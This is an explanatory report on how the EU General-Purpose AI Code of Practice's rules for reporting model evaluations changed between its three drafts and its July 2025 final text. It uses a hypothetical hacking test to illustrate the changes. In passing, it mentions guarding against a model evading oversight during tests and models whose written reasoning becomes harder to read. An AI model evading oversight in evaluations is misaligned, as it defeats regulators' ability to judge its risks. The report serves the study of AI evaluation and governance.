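# How evaluation reporting duties changed across the 2024–2025 drafts of the EU's AI safety code

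## The Code, its three drafts and final text, and the Model Report

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. It covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other firms build into their products. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to every provider, meaning any company that places such a model on the EU market. Its third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

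The Code's rules on testing are in its safety chapter. Providers that have signed the Code, called Signatories, promise to run model evaluations (tests of what a model can do, tends to do or causes) and report on them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Independent experts wrote the Code between October 2024 and July 2025, publishing three drafts before the final text. The reporting duties changed between versions, sometimes towards more disclosure and sometimes towards less.

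### What the AI Act requires

The Act covers evaluation in a few lines. Providers must draw up technical documentation of their models and keep it up to date. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026, this documentation must include the model's "training and testing process and the results of its evaluation". Providers give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Providers of open-source models are exempt from these duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

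Annex XI sets the minimum contents. Section 1, the general part, applies "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model" (Future of Life Institute, *Annex XI*). Section 2 applies only to models with systemic risk. It begins by requiring a detailed description of the provider's evaluation strategies and their results, which may be based on public test protocols or on other methods (Council's version, *Annex XI*, 2024).

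Article 55 adds a duty to evaluate models with systemic risk. Providers must do this "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and the provider must document that testing. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

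These provisions do not specify how many tests are enough, how hard a company's testers should try to draw out a model's abilities, whether anyone outside the company should check the work, or when the regulator should receive the results. European harmonised standards, which normally supply such detail in EU product law, did not yet exist. The Chairs, the independent experts who wrote the Code, described it in the preamble to the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) as a bridge until the EU adopts those standards.

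Article 56 of the AI Act, the legal basis for the Code, directs the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice and allows reporting commitments to vary with a provider's size. Neither the Council nor the European Parliament had proposed such codes in its own version of the Act. The codes were added in the final negotiations, apparently by way of a November 2023 paper in which France, Germany and Italy opposed "un-tested norms" for the most general models and suggested mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct.

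Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties to evaluate and document bind all providers of models with systemic risk. A signatory may rely on the Code to show that it meets these duties, while a company that does not sign must, under Article 53, demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. A provider can also sign only some chapters, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* it then loses the benefit of the Code for the others. However, from the first draft to the final text, the Chairs kept a statement that adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

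### Who wrote the Code, and when

The AI Office chose thirteen experts, five as chairs or co-chairs and eight as vice-chairs, to lead four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, and three covered systemic risk. According to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the selection criteria were expertise, experience, independence (including the absence of financial interests) and a balance of gender and geography. The AI Office gave the experts organisational support and legal advice. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance.

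This division spread evaluation reporting across three parts of the first draft. The rules on evaluations were in the part on risk assessment, the report to the AI Office was in the part on technical safeguards, and the rules on outside experts and publication were in the part on governance. Three groups were therefore drafting rules that one company would have to follow together. The Chairs conceded in the second draft that they had spent more time refining individual commitments than making the parts fit together.

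The AI Office's first call for input on the code closed in September 2024 with 427 submissions, and a survey on the first draft brought 354 more. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the working groups and workshops had around 1,000 participants by spring 2025, including companies, academics, civil society groups, member state representatives and observers from abroad. The Chairs also held separate workshops with providers.

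The Chairs published the first draft on 14 November 2024 and took written comments until 28 November. They published the second on 19 December, with comments open until 15 January 2025, and the third on 11 March, with comments open until 30 March. The longest comment period, for the second draft, lasted just under four weeks and ran over Christmas.

The Chairs called the first draft "light in detail" and said that its gaps, especially in the key performance indicators (KPIs, measurable targets attached to a measure), came from lack of time and were not final decisions. In the second draft they warned that new passages might not survive and that they might not yet have worked on unchanged ones. A duty that first appears in the second draft, in December 2024, may therefore be one they had meant to include all along. Later changes are better evidence of a choice, since the Chairs had promised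 to weigh each commitment properly before the third draft.

The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code (the first draft gave it as 1 May). When the third draft came out in March, the Commission still expected a final text in May. The Chairs delivered it on 10 July, 69 days late and 23 days before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The August date was the firmer deadline, because Article 56 allowed the Commission to impose its own common rules if no code was finished by then.

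The numbering changed with each version, and sometimes the layout did too. The table shows where the provisions on evaluation reporting appear in each version. The numeral II in the third draft marks its section on systemic risk.

| Subject | First draft (14 November 2024) | Second draft (19 December 2024) | Third draft (11 March 2025) | Final text (10 July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Measure 7 | Commitment 4 | Commitment II.1 | Commitment 1 |
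| Model Report | Measure 13 | Commitment 5 | Commitment II.8 | Commitment 7 |
| Evaluation rules | Measure 10 | Commitment 10 | Commitment II.4 | Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3 |
| External evaluation | Measure 17 | Commitment 16 | Commitment II.11 | Appendix 3.5 |
| Publication | Measure 22 | Commitment 21 | Commitment II.16 | Measure 10.2 |
| Top-level items on systemic risk | 17 | 19 | 16 | 10 |

The last row does not reliably show how much the Chairs cut. Between the third draft and the final text, they merged several commitments and moved the detailed evaluation rules, including those on external evaluation, into an appendix. Signatories must follow that appendix when they carry out a full risk assessment, so moving a rule there did not make it less binding. Whether the rule itself became weaker depends on its wording.

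### The Framework and the Model Report

Providers report mainly through two documents, the Framework and the Model Report. The Framework describes a provider's ongoing approach to assessing and reducing systemic risks across all its models. The Model Report applies that approach to a particular model and sets out the model's risks, the tests the provider ran, the safeguards it chose and its reasons for going ahead. The first draft called the Model Report the Safety and Security Report, and the Chairs changed the name in the second draft.

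*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, the final text by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out the contents of the Framework most clearly. A signatory describes the levels of systemic risk, or tiers, that it has defined in advance, and the criteria by which it will judge a risk acceptable. For each tier, it outlines the safeguards it would need. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and names who in the company is responsible for what. If governments or other outsiders have a say in whether a model goes ahead, the signatory describes how.

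A company might set a tier at the point where a model could give an untrained person real help with making a biological weapon, and write in its Framework that any model reaching that tier needs strict filters before release. It then tests its next model for that ability and puts the results in the Model Report. The AI Office can compare the results with the company's commitments, which it could not do with either document alone. However, the company sets the tiers itself and can set them leniently.

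The evidence for the Model Report comes from a full risk assessment, which a signatory must complete at least once before placing the model on the market. The signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. The analysis uses model evaluations along with other sources, such as literature reviews, incident databases, estimates of the likelihood and severity of harm, and monitoring once the model is on the market.

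During development, signatories also run lighter tests at trigger points they set in the Framework, for example after a certain amount of training. The Code exempts these tests from the detailed standards of Appendix 3. A poor result can oblige the signatory to investigate further or to start a full assessment early.

The Framework and the Model Report also follow different schedules. A signatory must confirm its Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before the model reaches the market. It must then give the AI Office unredacted access to the Framework within five business days. The signatory reviews the Framework at least every twelve months and logs each change. It must provide a Model Report for each new model and update the report when the risks change materially.

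The Code's reporting duty goes further than the wording of the Act. Under Article 53, a provider keeps a file and produces it on request, whereas a signatory to the Code sends its Framework and Model Reports to the AI Office without being asked. The Chairs put some limits on this burden by tying the level of detail to the size of the risk and stating that small and medium-sized companies may be exempt from some reporting commitments. The information also falls under the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the Act, so the public cannot necessarily read what the AI Office receives.

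### Approval and enforcement

According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the Code adequate on 1 August 2025, a day before the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. The European Commission states that most of the relevant providers have signed it. The signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to keep the Code's application consistent.

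For the first year the AI Office could not penalise anyone under these rules. It received information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now request information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, require safeguards, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines run up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For models already on the market before August 2025, the powers start a year later, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). A regulation on how the Commission conducts its own evaluations and fine proceedings entered into force on 10 August 2026. It covers the technical access that providers must give and the choice of independent experts. The Future of Life Institute's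 *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the regulation.

The first formal requests for information went out within weeks, on 24 August 2026 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* supports that date. It reported on 26 August that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had confirmed that the Commission used its new powers for the first time that week. The date of 29 August in Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* must therefore be wrong. According to the Mondaq article, one set of requests concerned safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations, and the other concerned copyright and training data.

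The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient. For ordinary AI systems, Mondaq explains, nobody has to answer a simple request. But under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a provider of a general-purpose model "shall supply the information requested", and the request must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission can use the same article to obtain the evaluation records of a company that never signed the Code and so sends no Model Report.

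In October, Virkkunen said the safety requests had gone to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Chinese firms had also received requests. She said that because the models had become so hard to assess, the Commission had also sent the companies guidance on how to do an external evaluation.

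The Code appears not to have changed since the Chairs finished it in July 2025. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026), a report on how to interpret Commitment 8, still follows the numbering of the final text. However, according to the Commission, EU legislators used the AI Omnibus, a package of changes to the Act, to amend the procedure for judging whether a code is adequate. A future revision of the Code would have to go through the new procedure.

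## What providers had to report about evaluation methods and results

Across the four texts, the Chairs made some of the Model Report's testing requirements much more specific and dropped others. Following one hypothetical test through the texts makes these changes easier to see.

Suppose a provider wants to know how well its new model can hack. Its testers give the model 40 exercises, each a deliberately weak computer system containing a hidden piece of text that the model has to find. They run every exercise five times and count it as solved if the model succeeds at least once. The model solves 18 exercises (45 per cent) with its safeguards switched off and four (10 per cent) with them on. The provider's Framework requires much stricter protection for models in the tier that starts at 50 per cent, so the new model is just below that tier.

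The test had several problems that the score does not show. The model solved all six exercises whose solutions are on the internet, and it may have seen those solutions in training. Without these exercises, its score falls to 12 out of 34, or 35 per cent. But the testers also had only one week to find good prompts and tools for the model, and a software fault stopped 20 of the 200 runs early. With more time and working software, the model might have scored above 50 per cent. The AI Office can judge the score only if the Model Report includes these details.

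### The first draft

Measure 13 of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required providers to write a report on each model with systemic risk that they developed, and to base their decisions about the model on that report. The report had to include the results of the provider's risk assessment before and after it applied safeguards, the results of its checks on whether the safety and security measures worked, and any cost-benefit analysis it used to justify a release. It needed enough scientific detail for others to assess the methods independently. It also had to include the results of a review of all this material by the company's own staff or, for more severe risks, by outsiders. The level of detail, the timing and the amount of outside scrutiny depended on how severe the risk was.

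Sub-Measure 10.9 added requirements for sharing evaluation results with the AI Office or the public. Providers had to present the results in a transparent and easily comparable format, and report the results' uncertainty and the methods' limitations.

For the hacking test, the provider would have reported both scores, 45 and 10 per cent, and how uncertain they were. With only 40 exercises, a score of 18 is compatible with a true success rate of about 30 to 60 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval), if the exercises are a fair sample of similar ones. The provider's own limit of 50 per cent lies within that range, so the AI Office would have known that the model might already be over it. The provider would also have had to report the six published solutions, because they were a limitation of the method.

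The first draft was vaguer about how much providers had to write about their methods. The Chairs required "high scientific rigour" without defining it, and asked respondents what the gold standard was and when providers should be free to depart from it. A provider could have described the hacking test in one paragraph and claimed this was enough detail for an independent assessment.

The last item on the list, Sub-Measure 13.8 ("Equivalency"), required any report that a provider shared with the AI Office to be the same as the one it used internally to decide on developing or releasing the model. Under Sub-Measure 20.3, the provider had to send its reports before making the decisions they concerned, in particular before placing a new model on the market. The AI Office would therefore have received the executives' decision paper before they acted on it, including any statement from the testers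 that one week was too short and that they expected the model to do better with more work.

### Why the Chairs removed Sub-Measure 13.8

The rule lasted five weeks. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Chairs explained that some respondents had advised against it because they considered it onerous and expected it to harm companies' internal decision-making. The Chairs gave the example of a legal department that might require strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. If the regulator will read the decision paper, a company's lawyers have a reason to control its contents, and therefore the research behind it, which might leave the company knowing less about its own model.

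This worry is reasonable, but it was a prediction, and the Chairs described no case of a company behaving this way under a similar rule. The rule was also narrower than the example suggests, because it covered what a company used for a decision, not everything its staff wrote. Still, a report meant to be the basis for a decision will draw on most of the important research, so the lawyers would probably have taken an interest in much more than the report.

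The Chairs replaced Sub-Measure 13.8 with Measure 5.3, under which a provider had to include "the reasoning and information used to justify a deployment decision". This was narrower than the old rule, which would have given the AI Office the arguments against release as well as those for it, if the executives had seen both. Measure 5.3 covered only what supported the provider's decision, so it would not on its own have brought the testers' complaint about having only a week to the AI Office. A company could also keep one document for its executives and write another for the regulator.

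The Chairs removed or narrowed several other items in the second draft. Providers still had to have the evidence reviewed as appropriate before deployment, but they no longer had to report the results of an internal review. The Chairs dropped the duty to include any cost-benefit analysis and instead encouraged providers to consider the benefits of a release. They also limited the Model Report to models that a provider places on the EU market, whereas the first draft had covered every model with systemic risk that the provider developed.

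The first draft would also have required providers to update an unfinished report during training, for example each time the effective computing power used had grown fourfold. The second draft kept the checks during training but dropped this report. The Chairs said they had made sure not to require extra documents and updates "when not necessary".

### Measures 5.1 to 5.3

In other respects the second draft was more demanding. Under Measure 5.1, the report's level of detail had to match the highest risk tier the model had reached or the provider expected it to reach in its lifetime. The report also had to be detailed enough for the AI Office to assess the methods, and the provider had to explain in the report why the level of detail met both conditions. As an example of when less detail might be acceptable, the Chairs said a provider could argue that its model was well behind the state of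 the art and much like models already on the EU market.

The model scored 45 per cent on the hacking test, below the tier at 50. But the level of detail also depended on expected tiers, so if the provider planned to give the model better tools after release and expected them to push the score above 50, it would have had to write the report in the detail appropriate to the higher tier from the start.

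Measure 5.2 required providers to report the results of risk assessment throughout the model's development and deployment, and to compare the risk with and without safeguards. They also had to describe the safeguards and their limitations. In the example, the provider would have given both scores and explained what lowered the second one, such as a filter that blocks requests for attack code. If users could get past the filter by splitting a request into harmless-looking parts, the provider would have had to discuss that too. The first draft had required results on how well the safeguards worked but had not expressly required providers to discuss the safeguards' weaknesses in the report.

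Under Measure 5.3, the provider also had to set out a clear chain of reasoning from the evidence to its claim that the model was safe enough to release. For the hacking test, the provider might argue that the model scores below the tier even without safeguards, that the filter cuts the score to 10 per cent, and that the filter holds up against users who try to get round it, so the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Office could question each step, and would probably start with the claim that the model is below the tier. The provider also had to state the conditions under which its conclusions would no longer hold, for example if somebody published much better hacking tools that worked with the model.

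The Chairs attached percentage targets to some of these duties, which they dropped again in the third draft.

### What counted as a rigorous test

In Measure 10.3 of the second draft, the Chairs answered their earlier question about scientific rigour by defining a rigorous evaluation as one with high internal and external validity and appropriate levels of reproducibility and portability. In the final text, Samwald and colleagues kept all of these criteria except portability and moved the definitions to the glossary.

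| Quality | Second draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The results represent the truth in the test setting and do not come from flaws in the method. Examples: large enough samples, statistical significance, evidence that the model did not train on the test questions. | The results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and free from flaws that could undermine them. Most of the same examples, plus guarding against biased human labelling and against the model evading oversight. |
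| External validity | The results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. Examples: involving domain experts, drawing out the model's abilities, keeping test questions secret, recording how the test differs from the real world. | Similar definition. Examples: recording the test environment, how it differs from the real world and how varied it is. |
| Reproducibility | Other people can get consistent results from the same data, methods, code and conditions. Examples: peer review, secure release of data and code. | Similar definition. The examples now include releasing data and code to the AI Office and using public interfaces, standards and tools. |
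| Portability | Other researchers can easily run the evaluation themselves. Examples: common interfaces and standards, tests that do not depend on one particular model. | Absent. |

The model may have remembered the six published solutions, which threatens the internal validity of the hacking test because the score may not measure hacking at all. The test may also lack external validity, because a real company network has staff who notice intruders and shut them out. An exercise usually does not, so a model that solves one might still fail against a real target. The test is reproducible if a second team with the same model, exercises and code also gets a score of about 45 per cent. It is portable if another company can run the 40 exercises on its own model without rebuilding them.

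Portability mattered more for comparing models than for judging a single one. If several providers could run the same hacking exercises, the AI Office could compare their scores. The first draft had similarly required results in an "easily comparable format". The final text requires neither portability nor a comparable format. It still advises providers to build on common interfaces and standards, but as an example of reproducibility instead of portability.

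Measure 10.3 also required providers to report how uncertain their results were and what limitations their methods had. Providers could depart from the standard of rigour where appropriate, for instance in preliminary and exploratory research, but they had to document this in the Model Report. Measure 5.2 repeated this duty and also required them to explain each departure. (It referred to "Measure 9.3", evidently an error for 10.3, since Commitment 9 had no numbered measures.) The Chairs also wanted signatories to aim for the standards of scientific peer review, with key results on the most severe risks reviewed as thoroughly as a paper submitted to a major machine learning conference or journal.

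These rules would have required the provider to be more open about the flaws in the hacking test than any other version whose duties are set out here. It would have reported the range of 30 to 60 per cent and the six published solutions. The Chairs listed appropriate elicitation, meaning drawing out a model's full abilities during a test, as one way of showing external validity. The provider therefore arguably had to document and explain the single week of work on prompts and tools as a departure from rigour. Measure 10.3 thus restored some of what the AI Office lost with Sub-Measure 13.8.

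### The third draft

In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Chairs said that they had refined the commitments and measures after reviewing feedback on the second draft, while keeping the Code's objectives. A sample Framework published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, appears to follow the third draft. It has headings for rigorous evaluations, safety margins and representative evaluations, which the second draft's rules on testing also covered. This suggests that the third draft, from March 2025, still covered these subjects.

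*Audit Cards* (2025), a paper on how to report AI evaluations, found two gaps in this draft's rules on the Model Report. The AI Office was to have access to the Model Report, the evaluation results and the models themselves, but providers did not have to describe how other outsiders could review the report and comment on it. Providers also did not have to report conflicts of interest, although the draft's definition of an independent external party appeared to require checks for them.

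If a consultancy had run the 40 hacking exercises while hoping to win other work from the provider, the provider would apparently have had to check whether the consultancy was independent enough, but the AI Office would not necessarily have learned about the check from the Model Report. The final text has the same gap. A signatory must explain its choice of external evaluator by reference to the qualification criteria, which cover expertise, information security and confidentiality but not independence. Independence is instead part of the definition of an external evaluator.

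### Methods and results in the final text

Measure 7.3 of the final text contains most of the rules on what to report about the tests, and its list is much more specific than the second draft's. Signatories must report all results of model evaluations that are relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. They must also describe how they conducted the evaluations, which tests and tasks were involved, how they scored them and how they elicited the model's abilities. Finally, they must compare the scores with human baselines where applicable, across versions of the model and across test settings.

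For the hacking test, the provider would have to describe the 40 exercises and explain that it counted an exercise as solved after one success in five runs. A model that succeeds in one run out of five on every exercise would score 100 per cent under this rule, but 20 per cent if the provider counted the share of successful runs. The provider would also have to describe the prompts and tools that its testers tried, and report the score of any professional security testers who had attempted the same exercises. None of the earlier lists had expressly required these details, although a provider might have needed some of them to meet the general standard of sufficient detail.

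The final text still requires signatories to compare risk with and without safeguards, but it now describes the risk without them as the risk "with the model fully elicited". Although the second draft's comparison rule did not mention elicitation, Measure 10.4 already required a state-of-the-art elicitation effort that matched the realistic abilities of people who might misuse the model. The final text keeps that minimum in Appendix 3 and refers to it in the comparison rule. If criminal hackers could be expected to spend a month building tools around the model, a week's work by the provider's testers would look inadequate under either text.

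The final text also requires the Model Report to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that others can interpret the results independently. In the hacking test, a sample would be the record of one run, from the instructions the model received to the commands it typed. The signatory must also include any particular runs that matter for understanding a risk, and must supply more random samples if the AI Office asks.

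Five samples are enough to reveal common problems but can easily miss rarer ones. In the hacking test, a software fault stopped 20 of the 200 runs. Five randomly chosen runs would have about a 41 per cent chance of including at least one of these, while 40 would have about a 99 per cent chance. The AI Office's right to ask for more samples is therefore important, but it has no reason to use that right unless it suspects a problem. The minimum is also the same for every evaluation, whether it consists of 40 exercises or 10,000 quiz questions.

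Another new item is a description of the access and other resources that the signatory gave its internal and any external evaluators. (External evaluators can send this information to the AI Office themselves.) The earlier drafts required providers to give evaluators enough time, model access and computing power, but the list of report contents did not include how much they had given. Under Appendix 3, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. The provider in the example would have to disclose that its testers had only one week with the model, which the AI Office could compare with the 20 days. Measure 5.3 would have let the provider leave this out, so the final text partly makes up for the loss of Sub-Measure 13.8.

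### Uncertainty, limitations and departures from rigour

Some of the second draft's reporting duties have no direct counterpart in the final text. Measure 7.3 does not expressly require a signatory to state how uncertain its test results are or what limitations its methods have. The only uncertainties it lists concern how people will use the model and build it into AI systems. A provider could therefore report the score of 45 per cent without the range of 30 to 60 per cent and argue that it had covered every item on the list.

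The AI Office would have good grounds to object. Signatories must provide "any information relevant to understanding" the results of their risk analysis, and under the glossary, a list introduced by "including" is only a minimum. The range is clearly relevant when the limit lies inside it. Signatories must also give details in the Model Report of their safety margin, the distance they keep between their assessment and the level of risk they consider unacceptable. The margin must account for uncertainties in the assessment, such as poor elicitation, so the provider would have to explain why five percentage points were enough. Still, the second draft's plain duty to report uncertainty was harder to avoid.

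The final text also drops the duty to document departures from rigour, because Appendix 3 no longer permits them in a full risk assessment and lighter tests during development do not have to meet the standard. But the change may discourage providers from disclosing weaknesses in their tests. Under the second draft, a provider could sometimes make a weak test acceptable by admitting its weaknesses, whereas now admitting that a test in the full assessment fell short means admitting a breach of the Code.

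The goal of matching scientific peer review has also disappeared, although peer review survives as an example of how to show reproducibility.

### The case for release and the rest of the report

The second draft's chain of reasoning became a "detailed justification" of why the risks are acceptable. The signatory must still state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, but if one of them occurs, the signatory now has grounds to update its Model Report. In the example, the provider might have named the release of better hacking tools as one of these conditions. If somebody published such tools six months later, the provider could not easily claim that its old report was still good enough.

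The signatory must also describe how it decided to proceed, including whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision. This requirement is closer to Sub-Measure 13.8 than anything in Measure 5.3 was, but the signatory still writes the account itself. Under Measure 10.1, it must record the key decisions in its risk assessment so that it can show the AI Office that it followed the Code. The AI Office may be able to use these records to see some of the internal reasoning behind a release, but only if it requests them.

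The second draft placed all the technical documentation required by Annex XI of the AI Act in the Model Report. Under the final text, signatories instead keep a detailed description of the model's architecture and of their evaluations for at least ten years and provide it on request. This change affects reporting on the architecture more than on evaluations, because the Model Report still covers evaluation methods and results at length but needs only a high-level description of the architecture.

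Other parts of the report grew. Signatories must include a specification of how they intend the model to behave, including the topics on which it should refuse instructions and its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any user input. They must also outline how they intend to develop the model over the next six months. The second draft's short item on algorithmic improvements became a separate measure on changes to the wider risk landscape. One of its examples is a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to read, which would make it more difficult to check what the model was doing in a test such as the hacking exercises.

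Measure 5.1, which required providers to justify the level of detail, is no longer a separate rule. The principle that detail should match the risk is now in the recitals, the introductory statements that guide interpretation. Small and medium-sized companies, and the slightly larger firms the EU calls small mid-caps, may reduce the detail in their Model Reports to the extent necessary given their size and capacity.

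### When the AI Office receives the results

Under the first draft, providers would have sent their reports before the decisions. Under the final text, signatories must give the AI Office access to the report by the time they place the model on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. They may delay the report by up to 15 business days if they supply an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers that they are acting in good faith.

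The interim report must contain the reasons for proceeding and information on the wider risk landscape, but it can omit the material in Measure 7.3, which includes the evaluation results, descriptions of methods and random samples. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks while the AI Office had the provider's argument that the model's hacking ability was acceptable but little of the evidence needed to check it. A provider might voluntarily include the main scores to make its case more persuasive.

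The first draft required providers to revisit their risk assessment and update the report at least every six months while a model was deployed. The final text keeps the six-month interval only for a signatory's most capable models on the market. Even for these, the signatory can skip the update if the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, if the signatory will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed.

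For all models, the grounds for an update include a material improvement in evaluation methods. If researchers found a much better way to test hacking ability, for example, the provider might have to reassess its model even if the model had not changed. Each update must include a log of what changed and why, so the AI Office could see whether a result had risen, for example from 45 to 60 per cent.

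## Numerical targets for evaluations, added in December 2024 and dropped in March 2025

The Chairs used key performance indicators (KPIs) to specify how many of a provider's tests had to meet the second draft's definition of a rigorous test. Most KPIs set a percentage for the provider to reach. The Chairs published them on 19 December 2024 and withdrew them all on 11 March 2025.

### What the KPIs were for

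The second draft had three levels. A commitment set a general aim, the measures under it set out what providers had to do, and the KPIs tracked whether they had done it. Commitment 10, for example, covered collecting evidence about risks. Measure 10.3 required rigorous evaluations, and KPI 10.3.1 set the share of evaluations that had to show high validity.

In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Chairs said that providers should have "a clear understanding of how to meet Measures". For severe risks, they considered attaching several key performance indicators (KPIs) to one measure, so that a provider would have to act on the risk or show convincingly that severe harm was extremely unlikely. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the AI Office must aim for codes that include KPIs "as appropriate", so the Chairs were free to include or drop them.

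The Chairs called the KPIs "preliminary" and strongly encouraged comments on them. They labelled each set of KPIs in the part on systemic risk "Potential", but not the copyright KPIs. Some KPIs were unfinished. KPI 5.2.2, on how many departures from rigour a provider described in technical detail, had no target, and a KPI on protecting model weights appeared twice, the second time under a measure about publication.

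The Chairs also did not say what would happen if a provider missed a target. The list of contents for the Model Report did not include the provider's KPI scores, so the AI Office would have had to calculate them from the report or ask for them.

### The targets for evaluations

Suppose a large provider bases its Model Report on 40 evaluations, 12 for the highest risk tier and 28 for lower tiers. The hacking test described earlier would count as one of the 40, however many exercises it contains. The table gives the main targets and what the provider would have needed to meet them.

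| What the KPI measured | Target | Needed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| State-of-the-art evaluations, highest risk tier | 80% | 10 of 12 |
| State-of-the-art evaluations, lower tiers | 50% | 14 of 28 |
| Evaluations with high internal and external validity | 75% | 30 of 40 |
| Reproduced evaluations, highest tier | 50% | 6 of 12 |
| Fully portable evaluations | 25% (0% for small and medium-sized firms) | 10 of 40 |
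| Evaluations with reported uncertainty | 100% | 40 of 40 |
| Engineering hours on elicitation, highest tiers, compared with the largest non-safety project | 75% | Depends on the project |
| Engineering hours on elicitation, lower tiers, same comparison | 33% | Depends on the project |

Under other KPIs, the provider would have had to rerun all 12 of its highest-tier evaluations and 14 of the other 28 every six months. Four of the 40 would have had to allow some forecasting of what later models might do, although the measure behind this target only encouraged such forecasting. A large provider would also have had to spend 10 per cent of its research hours on exploratory safety research, share its best practices with ten other parties and share three new evaluation tools with at least five other providers or evaluators.

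### Which targets the AI Office could have checked

The uncertainty target was the easiest to check, because the AI Office could count how many of the 40 results came with a statement of uncertainty. However, any such statement would have qualified. A provider that gave the hacking score as "45 per cent, with some uncertainty" would have done as well on this KPI as one that gave a range of 30 to 60 per cent.

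Whether a test had been reproduced was also mostly a factual question, provided that the Model Report named the people who had repeated it. However, the KPI did not specify whether a repeat by a second team at the same company was enough.

The state-of-the-art targets depended on researchers' opinions. Under Measure 10.2, a method was state of the art if most AI safety researchers would accept it as among the best indicators of a model's abilities, tendencies or effects. The Chairs excluded saturated benchmarks, on which models already score close to the maximum, and any method that the AI Office listed as insufficiently rigorous. The AI Office could therefore have removed some evaluations from a provider's count, but it would have struggled to confirm that the rest qualified, because nobody regularly polls researchers about which methods are best.

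"High" validity was harder still, because the Chairs gave examples of how to show validity but no scale for it. One reviewer might reject the hacking test because six of its solutions were on the internet. Another might accept it once the provider had removed those six exercises. If the provider claimed exactly 30 valid evaluations, the first reviewer's rejection would reduce the count to 29, or 72.5 per cent, and the provider would miss the target. The term "fully portable" required a similar judgement.

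The elicitation targets were the least clear. The AI Office could not have checked them from the Model Report, because they depended on the provider's records of working hours. The wording also allowed very different readings. The KPI referred to the "average percentage" of engineering hours spent on elicitation compared with the largest internal non-safety project. If the provider had to average across single evaluations, each of the 12 highest-tier tests would need three-quarters of that project's hours, and each of the 28 others a third. Together, the 40 tests would take about 18 times as many hours as the project.

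If the percentages applied to each group of tests as a whole, the total would be slightly more than the hours spent on the one project. Under Measure 10.4, providers were to roughly match the *elicitation* effort in their leading non-safety projects, which suggests a still smaller total. The Chairs presumably did not intend the first reading, but a provider could not have been sure which of the other two they meant.

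### Why the Chairs dropped them

After 336 submissions on the second draft, the Chairs removed every KPI and "instead sharpened the reporting Commitments" (*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). They also told readers not to expect KPIs in the final text.

In notes under the individual measures, the drafters usually explained that they dropped the KPIs because these were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a provider could meet the letter of a target while defeating its purpose. They gave this reason for the targets on state-of-the-art methods, rigour, exploratory research, sharing and monitoring after release. They added that the sharing targets might also have created perverse incentives and that the monitoring targets were inflexible. They dropped the elicitation targets because counting engineering hours did not suit the size and structure of many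 providers and would not have been sufficient anyway.

The Chairs did not give an example of gaming, but the provider could do it by leaving weak evaluations out of its report. If only 26 of its 40 evaluations (65 per cent) have high validity, omitting the six weakest raises the share to 26 of 34 (76 per cent), which meets the target without improving any test. The AI Office would then know less, and the omitted results might be the worrying ones.

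By contrast, a provider could get closer to the reproduction target without having any more tests reproduced. A provider with four reproduced tests out of 12 could reach eight out of 16 by adding four public benchmarks that other researchers had already reproduced. It could also classify a difficult test as evidence for a lower tier, which had no reproduction target and a threshold for state-of-the-art methods of 50 per cent instead of 80.

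The Chairs anticipated this problem. They wrote in the second draft that KPIs should withstand attempts at circumvention and avoid unnecessary proxies, and that the AI Office would watch for weak KPIs. They could have made some targets harder to game by counting every evaluation a provider ran, not just those it chose to use in the Model Report. That would have stopped providers from leaving out weak tests, but not from adding easy ones or moving tests between tiers.

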